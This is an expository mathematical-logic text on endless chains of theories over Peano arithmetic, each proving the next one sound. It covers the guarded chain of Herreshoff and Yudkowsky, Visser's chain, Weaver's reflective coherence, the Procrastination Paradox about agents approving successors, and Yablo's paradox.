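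Apart from PA's basic arithmetic, the argument by way of χ uses only the fact that every theory in the chain contains PA. It works equally well for a chain whose members all contain ZFC, and then ZFC must not prove D. A designer may therefore use ZFC to prove that a chain over PA goes on for ever, as long as the theories in the chain do not all contain ZFC. In a line of agents, each agent can prove that its child's theory is consistent, but the axioms that all the agents share do not suffice to prove that every agent can do this.

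The argument for χ breaks down at the bottom of a finite tower, for a reason that also suggests how an endless tower could avoid inconsistency. Take T+3, T+2, T+1 and T, where T is PA, and suppose that PA proves all four inconsistent. The upper three are then inconsistent, because each also proves that the theory below it is consistent. But PA has no axiom about a theory below it, so the supposition implies only that PA proves its own inconsistency. This is not a contradiction, as the theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" illustrates.

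So an endless chain might be consistent if PA could not rule out that it ends somewhere. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes such a chain from the same workshop, in which T_n asserts the consistency of T_{n+1} only on a condition that PA can check for each n but cannot prove for all n. Fallenstein then uses the contrapositive of the theorem to conclude that PA cannot prove D, since T_0 is consistent.

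## A condition that makes the endless chain consistent

Herreshoff and Yudkowsky repaired the simplest endless chain by making every soundness axiom conditional. The condition concerns the set theory ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", and call it the guard. With PA as the base, T_n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

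> If ψ(n), then for all x: if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The definition is circular, as before, and self-reference again makes it work. A computer can write down each axiom from n and φ, so the uniqueness theorem that Stiennon wrote up applies here, and any two chains that satisfy the definition have the same theorems.

Without guards, the only solution to the equations was the sequence in which every theory is inconsistent. That sequence does not satisfy the guarded equations. Suppose that every U_n is PA + "0 = 1". Since U_{n+1} proves everything, the guarded axioms about it amount to "ψ(n) is false". The equations would then require PA to prove that, for every n, PA + "ψ(n) is false" is inconsistent. But if some n coded a contradiction in ZF, PA would prove this by calculation, so adding "ψ(n) is false" would add nothing and PA itself would be inconsistent. PA would therefore have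 to prove that if PA is consistent, no such n exists and ZF is consistent. Since ZF proves that PA is consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Checking one number at a time

If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, then ψ(n) is true for every n. A computer can settle each case by decoding n and checking whether the result is a ZF proof of 0 = 1, and PA can reproduce the calculation. So PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. T_5, for example, proves ψ(5), so the condition drops out of its axioms, leaving the soundness schema of T_6. In the same way, every T_n proves the full soundness schema of T_{n+1}. The schema covers all formulas, so a parent that reasons in T_n can approve a child that reasons in T_{n+1} whatever the logical form of the goal. The check takes the parent little computation. In any ordinary coding,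 small numbers do not code proofs, and for large ones the work grows modestly with the number of digits.

PA does not prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which is the statement that ZF is consistent. If PA proved it, ZF would too, because every theorem of PA is also a theorem of ZF (with numbers read as sets). ZF would then again prove its own consistency.

A guard can be provable for each n but not for all n at once and still fail to make the chain consistent. Put PA in place of ZF, so that the guard is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA still proves each instance and cannot prove the general statement, but a proof by cases now works in PA. If n does not code such a proof, T_n has the soundness schema of T_{n+1} and so proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. If n does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent, and T_n, which contains PA, proves everything, including that T_{n+1} is consistent. So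 PA proves the sentence D, "for every x, T_x proves that T_{x+1} is consistent". No consistent listable chain over PA allows that, so this chain is inconsistent, like the one without guards.

If the guard uses ZF, the second case fails, because a contradiction in ZF need not make PA inconsistent. At the number where the guard failed, T_n would then be an ordinary consistent theory that does not vouch for anything.

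### What the chain would be if ZF were inconsistent

Suppose 3 is the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. Every axiom that T_3 adds to PA begins "if ψ(3)". PA refutes ψ(3) by calculation, so it proves all these axioms, and T_3 has the same theorems as PA. Since ψ(2) is true, T_2 is PA plus the soundness schema of T_3, which makes T_2 the theory PA+1. By the same reasoning, T_1 is PA+2 and T_0 is PA+3. The theories T_0 to T_3 therefore all belong to the ascending tower, which is sound.

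The theories after T_3 depend on the wording of the guard. ψ(n) as defined above concerns only the number n. The alternative wording is "no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". Once this is false for some n, it is false for every larger n. An inconsistent theory has infinitely many proofs of 0 = 1, since repeating a line of a proof gives a longer proof. If the next code of such a proof after 3 were 7, the two versions would be as follows.

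| Theory | Guard: n is not a proof | Guard: nothing up to n is a proof |
|---|---|---|
| T_0 | PA+3 | PA+3 |
| T_1 | PA+2 | PA+2 |
| T_2 | PA+1 | PA+1 |
| T_3 | PA | PA |
| T_4 | PA+3 | PA |
| T_5 | PA+2 | PA |
| T_6 | PA+1 | PA |
| T_7 | PA | PA |

The single-number guard would break the chain into infinitely many finite towers, while the cumulative guard would make it one finite tower followed by PA forever. A reply under the forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* recommends the cumulative wording for a related chain, because a contradiction in ZF would then leave only finitely many levels to deal with.

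For the soundness chain, the choice does not affect the theorems, which can be shown with Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement "for every n with no code of a ZF contradiction below it, the two versions of T_n have the same theorems". Working in PA, suppose that PA proves E, and let n be any number with no such code below it. If n itself codes a contradiction, both versions of T_n are PA. If it does not, then no code lies below n+1 either, and PA can check this. So PA proves, by E, that the two versions of T_{n+1} have the same theorems. Their soundness schemas are then equivalent, and therefore so are the two versions of T_n. Thus PA proves that if PA proves E, then E holds, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E. If ZF is consistent, no such codes exist, so the two versions of T_n have the same theorems for every n.

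### Following the first false line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft proves T_0 consistent by tracing a supposed contradiction down the chain. The proof needs a theory with a truth predicate. This theory, called PA with truth, adds to PA a predicate "true" for the sentences of ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that give the truth of a sentence in terms of its parts. For example, "A and B" is true when both A and B are, and "for all x, A(x)" is true when A(n) is true for every number n. PA with truth also includes induction for formulas that contain the new predicate. It does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the predicate applies only to sentences that do not contain it.

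Inside PA with truth, suppose that T_0 proves 0 = 1.

1. The last line of the proof is false, so the proof has a first false line. Logical rules lead only from true lines to true lines, so the first false line did not come from earlier lines by a rule. It must be an axiom.
2. It isn't an axiom of PA, since those are all true. So it is a guarded axiom, "if ψ(0), then for all x, if T_1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)", for some formula φ.
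3. A conditional of this kind is false only if ψ(0) is true and, for some number c, T_1 proves φ(c) although φ(c) is false.
4. So T_1 has a proof whose last line is false. This proof too has a first false line, and the same reasoning shows that ψ(1) is true and that T_2 proves a false sentence.
5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n. In other words, ZF is consistent.

PA with truth therefore proves "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T_0 proved 0 = 1. PA with truth could verify that proof, so it would prove that T_0 is inconsistent and hence that ZF is consistent. ZF can define truth for arithmetic and prove everything that PA with truth proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is too.

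Only a contradiction in T_0 leads to this result. For any false theorem of T_0, the same reasoning leads from a false line to another false line one theory further down, and it concludes that ZF is consistent. That conclusion is not absurd in itself. It was absurd in the case of a contradiction because PA with truth could verify the starting point, whereas in general a theory cannot verify by calculation that a theorem is false. The argument therefore does not rule out that the theories prove false statements, and in fact they do.

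The remaining theories are consistent by induction. Suppose that T_n is consistent and T_{n+1} is not. Then T_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, and T_n proves that it does, so T_n proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. But by the soundness schema, T_n also proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. This contradicts the consistency of T_n, so T_{n+1} is consistent.

### Starting from an inconsistent ZF

A shorter proof uses the finite case directly. The forum reply credits it to Jacob Hilton. Fallenstein gives a variation of it and lists Hilton among the people whose earlier work the note builds on.

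We work in ZF and assume that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest number b codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. As in the case of 3, T_b has the same theorems as PA, T_{b−1} is PA+1, T_{b−2} is PA+2, and so on down to T_0, which is PA+b. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent for every number n, because it proves that PA and every finite stage of the tower are sound. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

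As before, if T_0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction, so ZF would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

One can assume that ZF is inconsistent while working in ZF. The assumption is a statement of arithmetic, and ZF does not refute it if ZF is consistent. It turns an endless chain, about which ZF could otherwise prove little, into a finite tower that can be analyzed completely in ZF.

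The forum reply gives this argument for a chain with truth predicates, and adds a step that also applies to the soundness chain. ZF can formalize the whole argument, including the appeal to Gödel's theorem. So ZF proves that T_0 is consistent if ZF is inconsistent, and also if ZF is consistent. It therefore proves that T_0 is consistent with no assumption about ZF's own consistency. Someone who doubts ZF gains nothing from this, because a proof in an inconsistent theory is worthless. But it shows that the consistency of T_0 is a weaker assumption than the consistency of ZF, which ZF cannot prove.

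ZF is also much stronger than the proof requires. Hilton's argument requires only that the theory in the guard be consistent and prove that every finite stage PA+b is consistent. The stage PA+ω+1 meets both conditions, so a chain guarded by it works equally well. PA does not prove that every finite stage is consistent, which is another way to explain why the chain with PA in the guard collapsed.

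Fallenstein ends the note with a version whose guard needs no outside theory. The guard is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T_0", which a self-referential definition permits. Fallenstein gives this version for a chain in which each theory asserts only the consistency of the next, but it also works for the soundness schema. Suppose that T_0 is inconsistent, and let b be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1 in it. Then T_b is PA, and T_0 is PA+b, which is consistent because all its axioms are true. This contradicts the supposition, so T_0 is consistent. The guard is then true of every number, and each theory vouches for the next as before. The proof doesn't use Gödel's theorem, and it assumes only that the finite stages of the ascending tower are consistent.

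### Visser's earlier chain

Logicians had such a chain a quarter century before the draft. Łełyk and Walsh credit Visser with a computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA in which each theory proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next. They restate the result with a slightly different proof. In their version, the program that lists the axioms checks the condition. To list T_n, it examines the numbers from 0 to n. If none codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, it prints the soundness schema of T_{n+1}, and otherwise it prints only the base theory. (The paper's formal definition has n − 1 where the construction needs n + 1.) Their consistency proof is the one that starts from an inconsistent ZF.

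Visser defined the sequence using the recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to themselves, while Łełyk and Walsh use Gödel's method for making formulas refer to themselves. They also replace PA with a weak fragment, BΣ1, which allows induction only for formulas of a simple form.

The weaker base gives almost the same chain, because the soundness schema restores the missing induction. Take any formula φ, and let A(n) be the statement "if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(n) holds". For each number n, the base theory proves A(n) by starting from φ(0) and applying the implication n times. The base theory also proves that, for every n, it proves A(n). A theory with the soundness schema for the base therefore proves that A(n) holds for every n, which is the induction axiom for φ. So every theory in the chain that has the schema contains PA.

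Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay answered Gaifman's question with chains in which every theory is sound but proves only the consistency of the next. In Visser's chain, as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, each theory vouches fully for the next, but the theories are not sound.

### How much strength the descendants keep

On the ascending tower, each generation of an agent's descendants can prove less than the one before, and a child at PA cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences end. On the guarded chain, T_n proves the soundness schema of T_{n+1}, which contains PA, so T_n contains PA+1. The same argument applies to T_{n+1}, so it also contains PA+1, and PA can prove this for any particular n. T_n therefore proves the soundness schema of PA+1 and contains PA+2. Repeating the argument shows that every T_n contains PA+k for every number k. An agent a million generations down the chain can still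 prove Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of PA+1,000.

Each theory in the chain is strictly weaker than the one before it. T_n proves every theorem of T_{n+1}, just as in the chain without guards, and it also proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem T_{n+1} cannot prove. Although this weakening never ends, every theory in the chain still proves everything provable at any finite level of the ascending tower.

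Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make the stronger claim that all the theories in the chain have the same proof-theoretic ordinal. This ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, is roughly the smallest ordinal along which the theory does not prove transfinite induction. For PA it is ε0. On the finite tower it shrinks at each step down, since PA+1 proves induction along ε0 and PA doesn't. If it stays the same along the guarded chain, the descendants lose no strength by this measure.

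Fallenstein's note argues for a slightly weaker claim than the draft's. The argument concerns the chain in which each theory asserts only the consistency of the next, but it also applies to the chain in the draft. Let α_n be the proof-theoretic ordinal of T_n. Since T_n proves everything that T_{n+1} proves, α_n is at least as large as α_{n+1}. A sequence of ordinals that never rises can fall only finitely many times, so from some n_0 on, all the theories have the same ordinal. A designer could discard the theories before T_{n_0} and keep an endless chain of constant strength. However, the argument gives no way to find n_0, and it does not show that n_0 is 0, as the draft's claim requires. For the consistency-only chain, Fallenstein conjectured that every ordinal equals that of PA, but remarked that there had been no time to check. The conjecture agrees with the standard fact that adding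 true Π1 statements to a theory leaves its proof-theoretic ordinal unchanged. That fact does not help with the chain in the draft, because the full soundness schema does not consist of Π1 statements.

Fallenstein's argument is also meant to hold for any sensible definition of the ordinal, but some usual definitions are not sensible for unsound theories. One of them measures how long the computable orders get that a theory proves to be free of endless descent. By this definition, PA + "PA is inconsistent" would be enormously strong, which is absurd, since it adds only one false sentence to PA. The reason is that any computable order, even one with an endless descent, can be cut off at the first number that codes a contradiction in PA. No such number exists, so the cut removes nothing. But the theory proves that one exists, so it proves that the cut-off order is finite and has no endless descent.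 Because the guarded theories are unsound too, the claim about their ordinals makes sense only if one fixes a standard notation for ordinals in advance and considers only the orders that it describes.

### A puzzle about rational belief

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present the chain as an answer to a philosophical puzzle from the mathematician Nik Weaver. His *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* disputes the standard view of how far predicative reasoning can go, which holds that someone who accepts only sets built up from below can establish each ordinal smaller than a certain ordinal Γ0, but not Γ0 itself. Weaver raises a general objection to limits of this kind. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set, then that person should be able to see this too. They could then go further, for example by asserting that the set is consistent, so the set did not contain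 everything they would accept.

Weaver lists several replies that a defender of the limit might give. The person might not recognize the infinite set as legitimate, or might use a language that cannot express its consistency. Or the person might see that each statement in the set has a proof they would accept, and still be unable to go on to accept them all. The draft quotes this last reply. Weaver has little sympathy for it, and finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block the step.

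The guarded chain supplies something close to such a set of beliefs. Someone who reasons in T_0 accepts every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … but cannot conclude that ψ holds of all numbers. This is not obviously irrational. In Weaver's case, a single argument leads from each ordinal on the list to the next, so anyone who understands induction should be able to reach all of them together. In the guarded chain, no argument leads from ψ(n) to ψ(n+1). Each instance has its own calculation, and the calculations have nothing in common that would explain why they all give the same result. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a reply to the draft, agrees that such cases are not worrying. Weaver's example is the statement that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 consecutive nines, which one could verify for each n without there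 being any uniform reason why it holds for all n.

The troubling case is when the reasoner can also prove that every instance is provable, yet cannot prove the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask whether a theory could avoid this. They call a theory reflectively coherent if, whenever it proves "for every n, I can prove A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". The guarded chain has this property across one step. If a parent T_n proves that its child T_{n+1} proves A(x) for every x, then the soundness schema lets T_n prove "for all x, A(x)".

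For a theory's own proofs, however, Weaver shows that no consistent listable theory containing PA is reflectively coherent. Let S be such a theory, and let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". One can then argue in S as follows:

1. Take any g. If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S, a finite calculation verifies this, so S proves A(g).
2. If g does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
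3. So for every g, S proves A(g).

If S were reflectively coherent, it would prove "for every g, A(g)", which expresses the consistency of S, and this is impossible by Gödel's theorem. The result applies to every T_n, so it contradicts the draft's general claim to have met the requirement. It also applies when S is ZF. In that case A(g) is the guard ψ(g), so ZF proves that it can prove every instance of the guard but does not prove that the guard always holds.

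Weaver's own remedy is to change what counts as sufficient reason to act. He adds to a theory a predicate "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification, and an axiom that a general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are. The enlarged theory proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent, because Weaver leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true, which would bring back the liar paradox. If the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. So a machine that acted on assertible sentences of arithmetic could use the step that reflective coherence demanded, without a chain of theories. It would have to accept assertibility as sufficient reason to act, even though its theory does not allow it to infer in general that assertible sentences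 are true.

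## Why the consistent chain proves false statements

Every theory in the guarded chain proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is false if ZF is consistent. Fallenstein calls these theories consistent but unsound. To avoid this defect, Fallenstein built the chain in which each theory asserts only the consistency of the next.

The falsehood comes from the guard. Let G be the sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", which expresses that ZF is consistent. The guard works because PA cannot prove G. Each theory T_n, however, refutes G.

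### Adding the guard to the theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft derives this by renumbering. In outline, if G is true, every guard holds and the chain behaves like the one without guards. T_0 + G then proves that T_1 + G is consistent. Raising every index by one, as in the simplest chain, seems to show that T_0 + G also proves its own consistency. T_0 + G would then be inconsistent, which means that T_0 refutes G.

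The renumbering step is as doubtful here as before, and the guards complicate it further. A proof in T_0 may contain the calculation showing that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF, and changing the numeral from 0 to 1 does not give the corresponding calculation for 1.

The doubt disappears if we add G to all the theories at once. Let U_n be T_n + G. For any n, one can argue in U_n as follows:

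1. Suppose that U_{n+1} proves 0 = 1.
2. Then T_{n+1} proves that G is false, because U_{n+1} has only one axiom more than T_{n+1}, namely G.
3. By G, ψ(n) holds. So the guarded axiom for the sentence "G is false" applies: if T_{n+1} proves that G is false, then G is false.
4. So G is false. But G is an axiom of U_n, so the supposition was wrong, and U_{n+1} is consistent.

PA can verify that this argument works for all n because U_n obtains each ψ(n) from G by the same single step of logic, whereas T_n needs a separate calculation for each one. PA therefore proves that, for every n, U_n proves the consistency of U_{n+1}. This is the sentence D for the enlarged chain, and PA cannot prove D for any consistent listable chain over PA, so every U_n is inconsistent. Since T_n + G proves 0 = 1, T_n proves that G is false.

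The false theorem, "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", is a Σ1 statement, so the theories are not even 1-consistent. The derivation needs only one axiom of the soundness schema, the one for this sentence.

The derivation does not assume that ZF is consistent. If ZF were inconsistent, the theorem would be true, and the theories up to the first contradiction would form a finite tower of sound theories. So whether or not ZF is consistent, the guarded chain does not give a designer an endless line of sound theories.

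### A finite tower of unknown height

Suppose a program goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. T_0 proves that the program halts. For any particular number of steps, T_0 also proves that the program is still running after that many, because PA can reproduce the calculation. An agent that reasons in T_0 would predict that the search will eventually succeed and, for any given date, that it will not have succeeded by then.

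The agent would also conclude that one of its own descendants will be unable to approve the next. T_0 proves that there is a smallest number b that codes a contradiction in ZF. As in the earlier case of b = 3, T_b then has the same theorems as PA, and T_0 is PA+b. T_0 also proves that PA is consistent and that T_{b+1} contains PA. By Gödel's second theorem, whose proof T_0 can reproduce, T_b does not prove the consistency of T_{b+1}. So the agent can prove that the failure comes b generations on, and that b is larger than any number it can write out, such as a million.

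The models of T_0 show why this combination is consistent. In every model, b is larger than every ordinary number. Inside the model, the chain is a finite tower of height b, and the guard fails at its end. T_0 therefore proves the starting assumption of Hilton's consistency argument.

### Other guards and other chains

Changing the guard does not help, because the argument used only the fact that G implies ψ(n) for every n. If the chain is built with any other formula of arithmetic θ(n) as its guard, the same reasoning shows that every theory in the chain proves that θ fails for some number. With Fallenstein's guard, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T_0", every theory in the chain, including T_0, proves that T_0 is inconsistent, although T_0 is consistent.

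The argument extends to any listable chain whose theories contain PA and in which each theory vouches for the next, so a cleverer construction without guards would not avoid the problem. Let V be the sentence "for every n, T_n vouches for T_{n+1}", which is true of such a chain, and add V to every theory. Working in T_n + V, suppose that T_{n+1} + V proves 0 = 1. Then T_{n+1} proves that V is false. Since T_n vouches for T_{n+1}, it follows that V is false, which contradicts the added axiom. So T_n + V proves that T_{n+1} + V is consistent.

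PA alone may be unable to prove that this holds for every n, but PA + V can, because V is the statement that the vouching never stops. The theorem ruling out chains with a provable descent applies to any base theory that all members contain, and the enlarged theories all contain PA + V. They are therefore inconsistent, so every T_n proves that V is false.

In every such chain, including Visser's of 1988, each theory therefore proves that some theory in the chain fails to vouch for the next. A designer can't remove the false theorem by discarding the first members, because the remaining theories form a chain of the same kind.

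### Agents that must press a button

The general result first appeared in Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), in a story about agents that put off a job. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky credits this theorem to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong and calls it the Procrastination Theorem. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the note among the results of the December workshop, although most of the work behind it dates from earlier workshops.

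Suppose a series of agents must press a button at least once, on any day. The agent in charge on day n reasons in T_n. If it has a proof in T_n that some later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone and hands over to its successor, which reasons in T_{n+1}. Otherwise, it presses the button itself. The rule seems safe because an agent leaves the job to others only when it has proved that one of them will do it.

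Agent 0 can reason that agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone. If agent 1 leaves it alone, then T_1 proves that some agent after agent 1 will press it, and because T_0 vouches for T_1, agent 0 can conclude that this is true. In both cases an agent after agent 0 presses the button, so agent 0 leaves it alone.

Agent 1 reasons in the same way about agent 2, and every later agent does the same about its successor. Every agent therefore proves that the button will be pressed, but none of them ever presses it.

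Fallenstein and Soares present this paradox as the counterpart of the Löbian obstacle: naive designs for self-modifying agents run into one or the other.

### The formula behind the story

To turn the story into a proof, we need a formula of arithmetic which says that some agent from n onwards presses the button. Agent k presses exactly when T_k does not prove that a later agent will, so the formula has to refer to itself. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a formula φ(n) that PA proves equivalent to

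> For some k ≥ n, T_k does not prove φ(k+1).

Each T_n proves φ(n+1). The argument in T_n is agent n's reasoning:

1. Either T_{n+1} proves φ(n+2), or it does not.
2. If it does not, then n+1 is a number k of the kind that φ(n+1) requires, so φ(n+1) holds.
3. If it does, then φ(n+2) holds, by the soundness axiom for φ.
4. In that case there is a k ≥ n+2 for which T_k does not prove φ(k+1). This k is also at least n+1, so φ(n+1) holds again.

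We can see from outside the chain that φ(n) is false for every n. φ(n) is the statement that T_k fails to prove φ(k+1) for some k ≥ n, but every T_k proves φ(k+1). Each T_n therefore proves a false statement, φ(n+1). The proof requires neither Löb's theorem nor Gödel's second theorem, and it doesn't depend on there being any agents. If agents followed a different rule and pressed the button on the first day, T_0 would still prove the false sentence φ(1).

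Since T_n has a false theorem, the ordinary natural numbers are not a model of it, and all its models are nonstandard. In a listable chain, the proof of φ(k+1) in T_k is a finite text that PA can check for each ordinary number k, so agent k leaves the button alone in every model of PA. But T_0 proves φ(1), so every model of T_0 has an agent that presses the button, and that agent's number must be larger than every ordinary number.

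### Why the reasoning works on a finite tower

The agents reason correctly when the line of successors ends. Suppose four agents reason in PA+3, PA+2, PA+1 and PA, in that order. For the last agent, PA refutes the claim that a later agent will press, because there is no later agent. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove the claim, so the last agent presses. The third agent proves in PA+1 that PA is consistent and therefore that the last agent will press. The first two agents also prove correctly that a later agent will press.

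In the guarded chain, T_0 proves that the line has such an end at agent b, whose theory has the same theorems as PA. φ(b+1) is the statement that some later theory does not prove every sentence. All these theories contain PA, so φ(b+1) implies that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. So T_0 proves that agent b will find no proof that a later agent presses the button, and will press it itself.

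T_0's two false predictions are therefore compatible, since in a finite tower of height b, the search for a contradiction in ZF would succeed and somebody would press the button.

If all the theories were sound, the agents could not procrastinate forever, because if nobody pressed, every T_k would prove φ(k+1), which would be false. In Fallenstein's chain, where T_n asserts only that T_{n+1} is consistent, the argument fails at step 3, because agent n may know that T_{n+1} proves φ(n+2) but cannot infer from the consistency of T_{n+1} that φ(n+2) is true. The theories in that chain are sound, so some agent does press.

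### Proofs that an agent can find in time

For a listable chain, φ(n) is a Σ2 statement because it says that there is a k such that, for every number p, p does not code a proof of φ(k+1) in T_k. The earlier example, "At some time the button gets pressed", was a Σ1 goal because anyone can check whether a given agent has pressed. But the agents in the story are idealized and press only if no proof exists, which no finite search can establish.

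A more realistic agent k would search for a proof up to some limit and press if it found none. Whether it presses can then be checked by computation, so "some agent from n onwards presses" becomes a Σ1 statement. The same four steps prove this statement, provided that the limit is a simple enough function of k for PA to prove that each search ends. But the agents procrastinate only if each finds its proof before reaching the limit.

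On the guarded chain, agent n's proof consists of one fixed argument and the short calculation that establishes ψ(n), so it fits within a generous length limit that increases with n. With such a limit, the agents prove a false Σ1 statement. In other chains, the proof that T_n vouches for T_{n+1} might be very long. Raising the limit does not obviously solve this, because the limit is part of the formula φ, and changing it changes the sentence the agents must prove. The general argument therefore yields a false Σ2 theorem, and leaves open whether some chain could prove only true Σ1 statements.

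### How the sequence has to be given

The theorem depends on how the sequence of theories is described. Writing φ requires a single formula of arithmetic, with n as a variable, that expresses "T_n proves the sentence with code y". Each T_n must vouch for T_{n+1} as this formula describes it, because PA may be unable to prove that a different formula describes the same axioms. The formula exists if one program, given any n, lists the axioms of T_n. But the sequence need not be listable, as long as arithmetic can describe it.

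Without this condition the theorem fails. Some computable orders, called Harrison orders, contain endless descents, none of which can be defined in the language of arithmetic, even with a truth predicate for arithmetic added. Self-reference still defines a tower of theories over PA along such an order, and each theory has the soundness schema of every theory below it.

A point is bad if an endless descent starts from it. The theory at any other point is sound, for the same reason as in an ordinary tower. If the theory at every bad point were unsound, one could start at a bad point, move to the lowest-numbered point below it whose theory is unsound, and repeat this forever. But a Harrison order has no endless descent that can be defined using only arithmetic and arithmetical truth, so at least one bad point has a sound theory. That theory contains the theories at all lower points, so they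 are sound too. Any endless descent from that point therefore gives an endless sequence of sound theories in which each one vouches for the next.

No line of agents could follow such a sequence. Each agent would have to choose a lower point for its child, and a program that always succeeded would compute an endless descending sequence. A Harrison order has no computable sequence of this kind, so every program for choosing the next theory must fail after finitely many generations.

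## Chains of truth predicates and Yablo's paradox

In every chain so far, a theory's trust in the next one concerns proofs. A parent could instead use a truth predicate, as in the theory PA with truth, and prove a single sentence stating that all theorems of the child's theory are true. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries to build an endless chain this way. The attempt runs into a paradox published by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and the repaired version proves that ZF is inconsistent, the same false theorem that the guarded chain proves.

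### Tarski's hierarchy upside down

A truth predicate Tr should satisfy the T-schema: for every sentence φ, Tr applies to φ if and only if φ. No consistent theory with Gödel's method of self-reference can have this schema for its whole language. Such a theory could form a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that Tr does not apply to it, and the schema would then give a contradiction. Tarski avoided this with a hierarchy of truth predicates. Tr_0 covers the sentences of plain arithmetic, Tr_1 covers sentences that may also contain Tr_0, Tr_2 covers sentences that may also contain Tr_0 and Tr_1, and so on. A liar sentence for Tr_1 contains Tr_1, so the schema for Tr_1 does not cover it.

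The post reverses the order. Tr_n now covers the sentences whose truth predicates all have numbers higher than n. The liar still causes no trouble, since no predicate covers sentences that contain it. Let T_n be PA together with the T-schemas for Tr_n, Tr_{n+1}, Tr_{n+2} and so on. The language of T_{n+1} has only the predicates from Tr_{n+1} onwards, so Tr_n covers all of it, and T_n can try to prove T_{n+1} sound:

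1. Tr_n applies to every axiom of T_{n+1}.
2. The rules of logic lead from sentences to which Tr_n applies to others to which it applies.
3. So Tr_n applies to every theorem of T_{n+1}.
4. By the T-schema for Tr_n, if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ.

The last line is the soundness schema of T_{n+1}, so T_n vouches for T_{n+1}. The same argument works for every n, and PA can verify it. This gives the simplest endless chain again, in which every theory is inconsistent.

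The post's author had not checked this argument in detail. It needs more than the T-schema, because line 2 uses the general laws of PA with truth, such as the one for "A and B". The T-schema gives this law for only one pair of sentences at a time, so the general laws have to be added as axioms. Line 1 covers the axioms for infinitely many predicates, so T_n also needs the laws in a form that holds for all levels at once.

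### Yablo's list

Yablo's paradox gives a direct contradiction, without a detour through soundness. It consists of an infinite list of sentences S_1, S_2, S_3, ..., where S_n is the sentence "all sentences after this one in the list are false". The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose that S_n is true. Then all later sentences are false, including S_{n+1}.
2. All sentences after S_{n+1} are false too, and that is all S_{n+1} claims. So S_{n+1} is true, which contradicts line 1. Hence S_n is false.
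3. This holds for every n, so all sentences after S_1 are false. But then S_1 is true.

Yablo first gave the example in 1985, and a short paper of 1993 made it well known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* traces the background to the philosopher Saul Kripke. In 1975 Kripke pointed out that one can construct a descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, and asked whether such a chain could produce the kind of sentence that causes trouble for truth. Visser, who had just studied the matching chain for provability, answered yes in 1989, independently of Yablo. His version is Yablo's list with a different truth predicate for each level, and it fits the reversed hierarchy exactly. Let Y_n be the sentence

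> For every k > n, Tr_k does not apply to Y_k.

All the truth predicates in Y_n have numbers above n, so Y_n belongs to the language that Tr_n is a truth predicate for. Yablo later concluded that Tarski's separation of languages is not enough to prevent paradox, and that the sequence of languages must also have a lowest one.

The button argument has the same structure. Each of its sentences amounts to the claim that *some* later theory T_k fails to prove its own sentence in the list, whereas each sentence in Yablo's list claims that *all* later sentences are untrue.

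Philosophers disagree about whether the list is free of circularity. Writing the list in arithmetic requires a single formula Y(x) whose instances are the sentences Y_n, and this formula refers to itself by Gödel's method. Graham Priest concluded that the paradox is self-referential.

### One axiom for each level

The informal argument relies on an unstated step that may not be available in a formal theory. Lines 1 and 2 show for any given n that S_n is false, but line 3 needs the general statement that every S_n is false. *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency* (Ketland, 2005) analyses this difference. The principle "for every n, S_n is true if and only if no later sentence is true" is inconsistent when taken as a single general statement. The proof uses only the facts that every number has a larger one and that "larger" is transitive, and does not depend on what "true" means.

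The infinite list of the principle's instances, one for each number n, is consistent. Ketland takes a nonstandard model of PA, picks an element b larger than every ordinary number, and makes the b-th sentence the only true one. For every ordinary n, S_n is then untrue and a later sentence is true, as the instance for n requires. The equivalence fails at b+1, but no axiom covers that case because b+1 is not an ordinary number. The instances are nevertheless ω-inconsistent, which here means that they prove separately that S_0 is untrue, that S_1 is untrue, and so on, but also prove that some sentence in the list is true. No model with only the ordinary numbers can therefore satisfy them.

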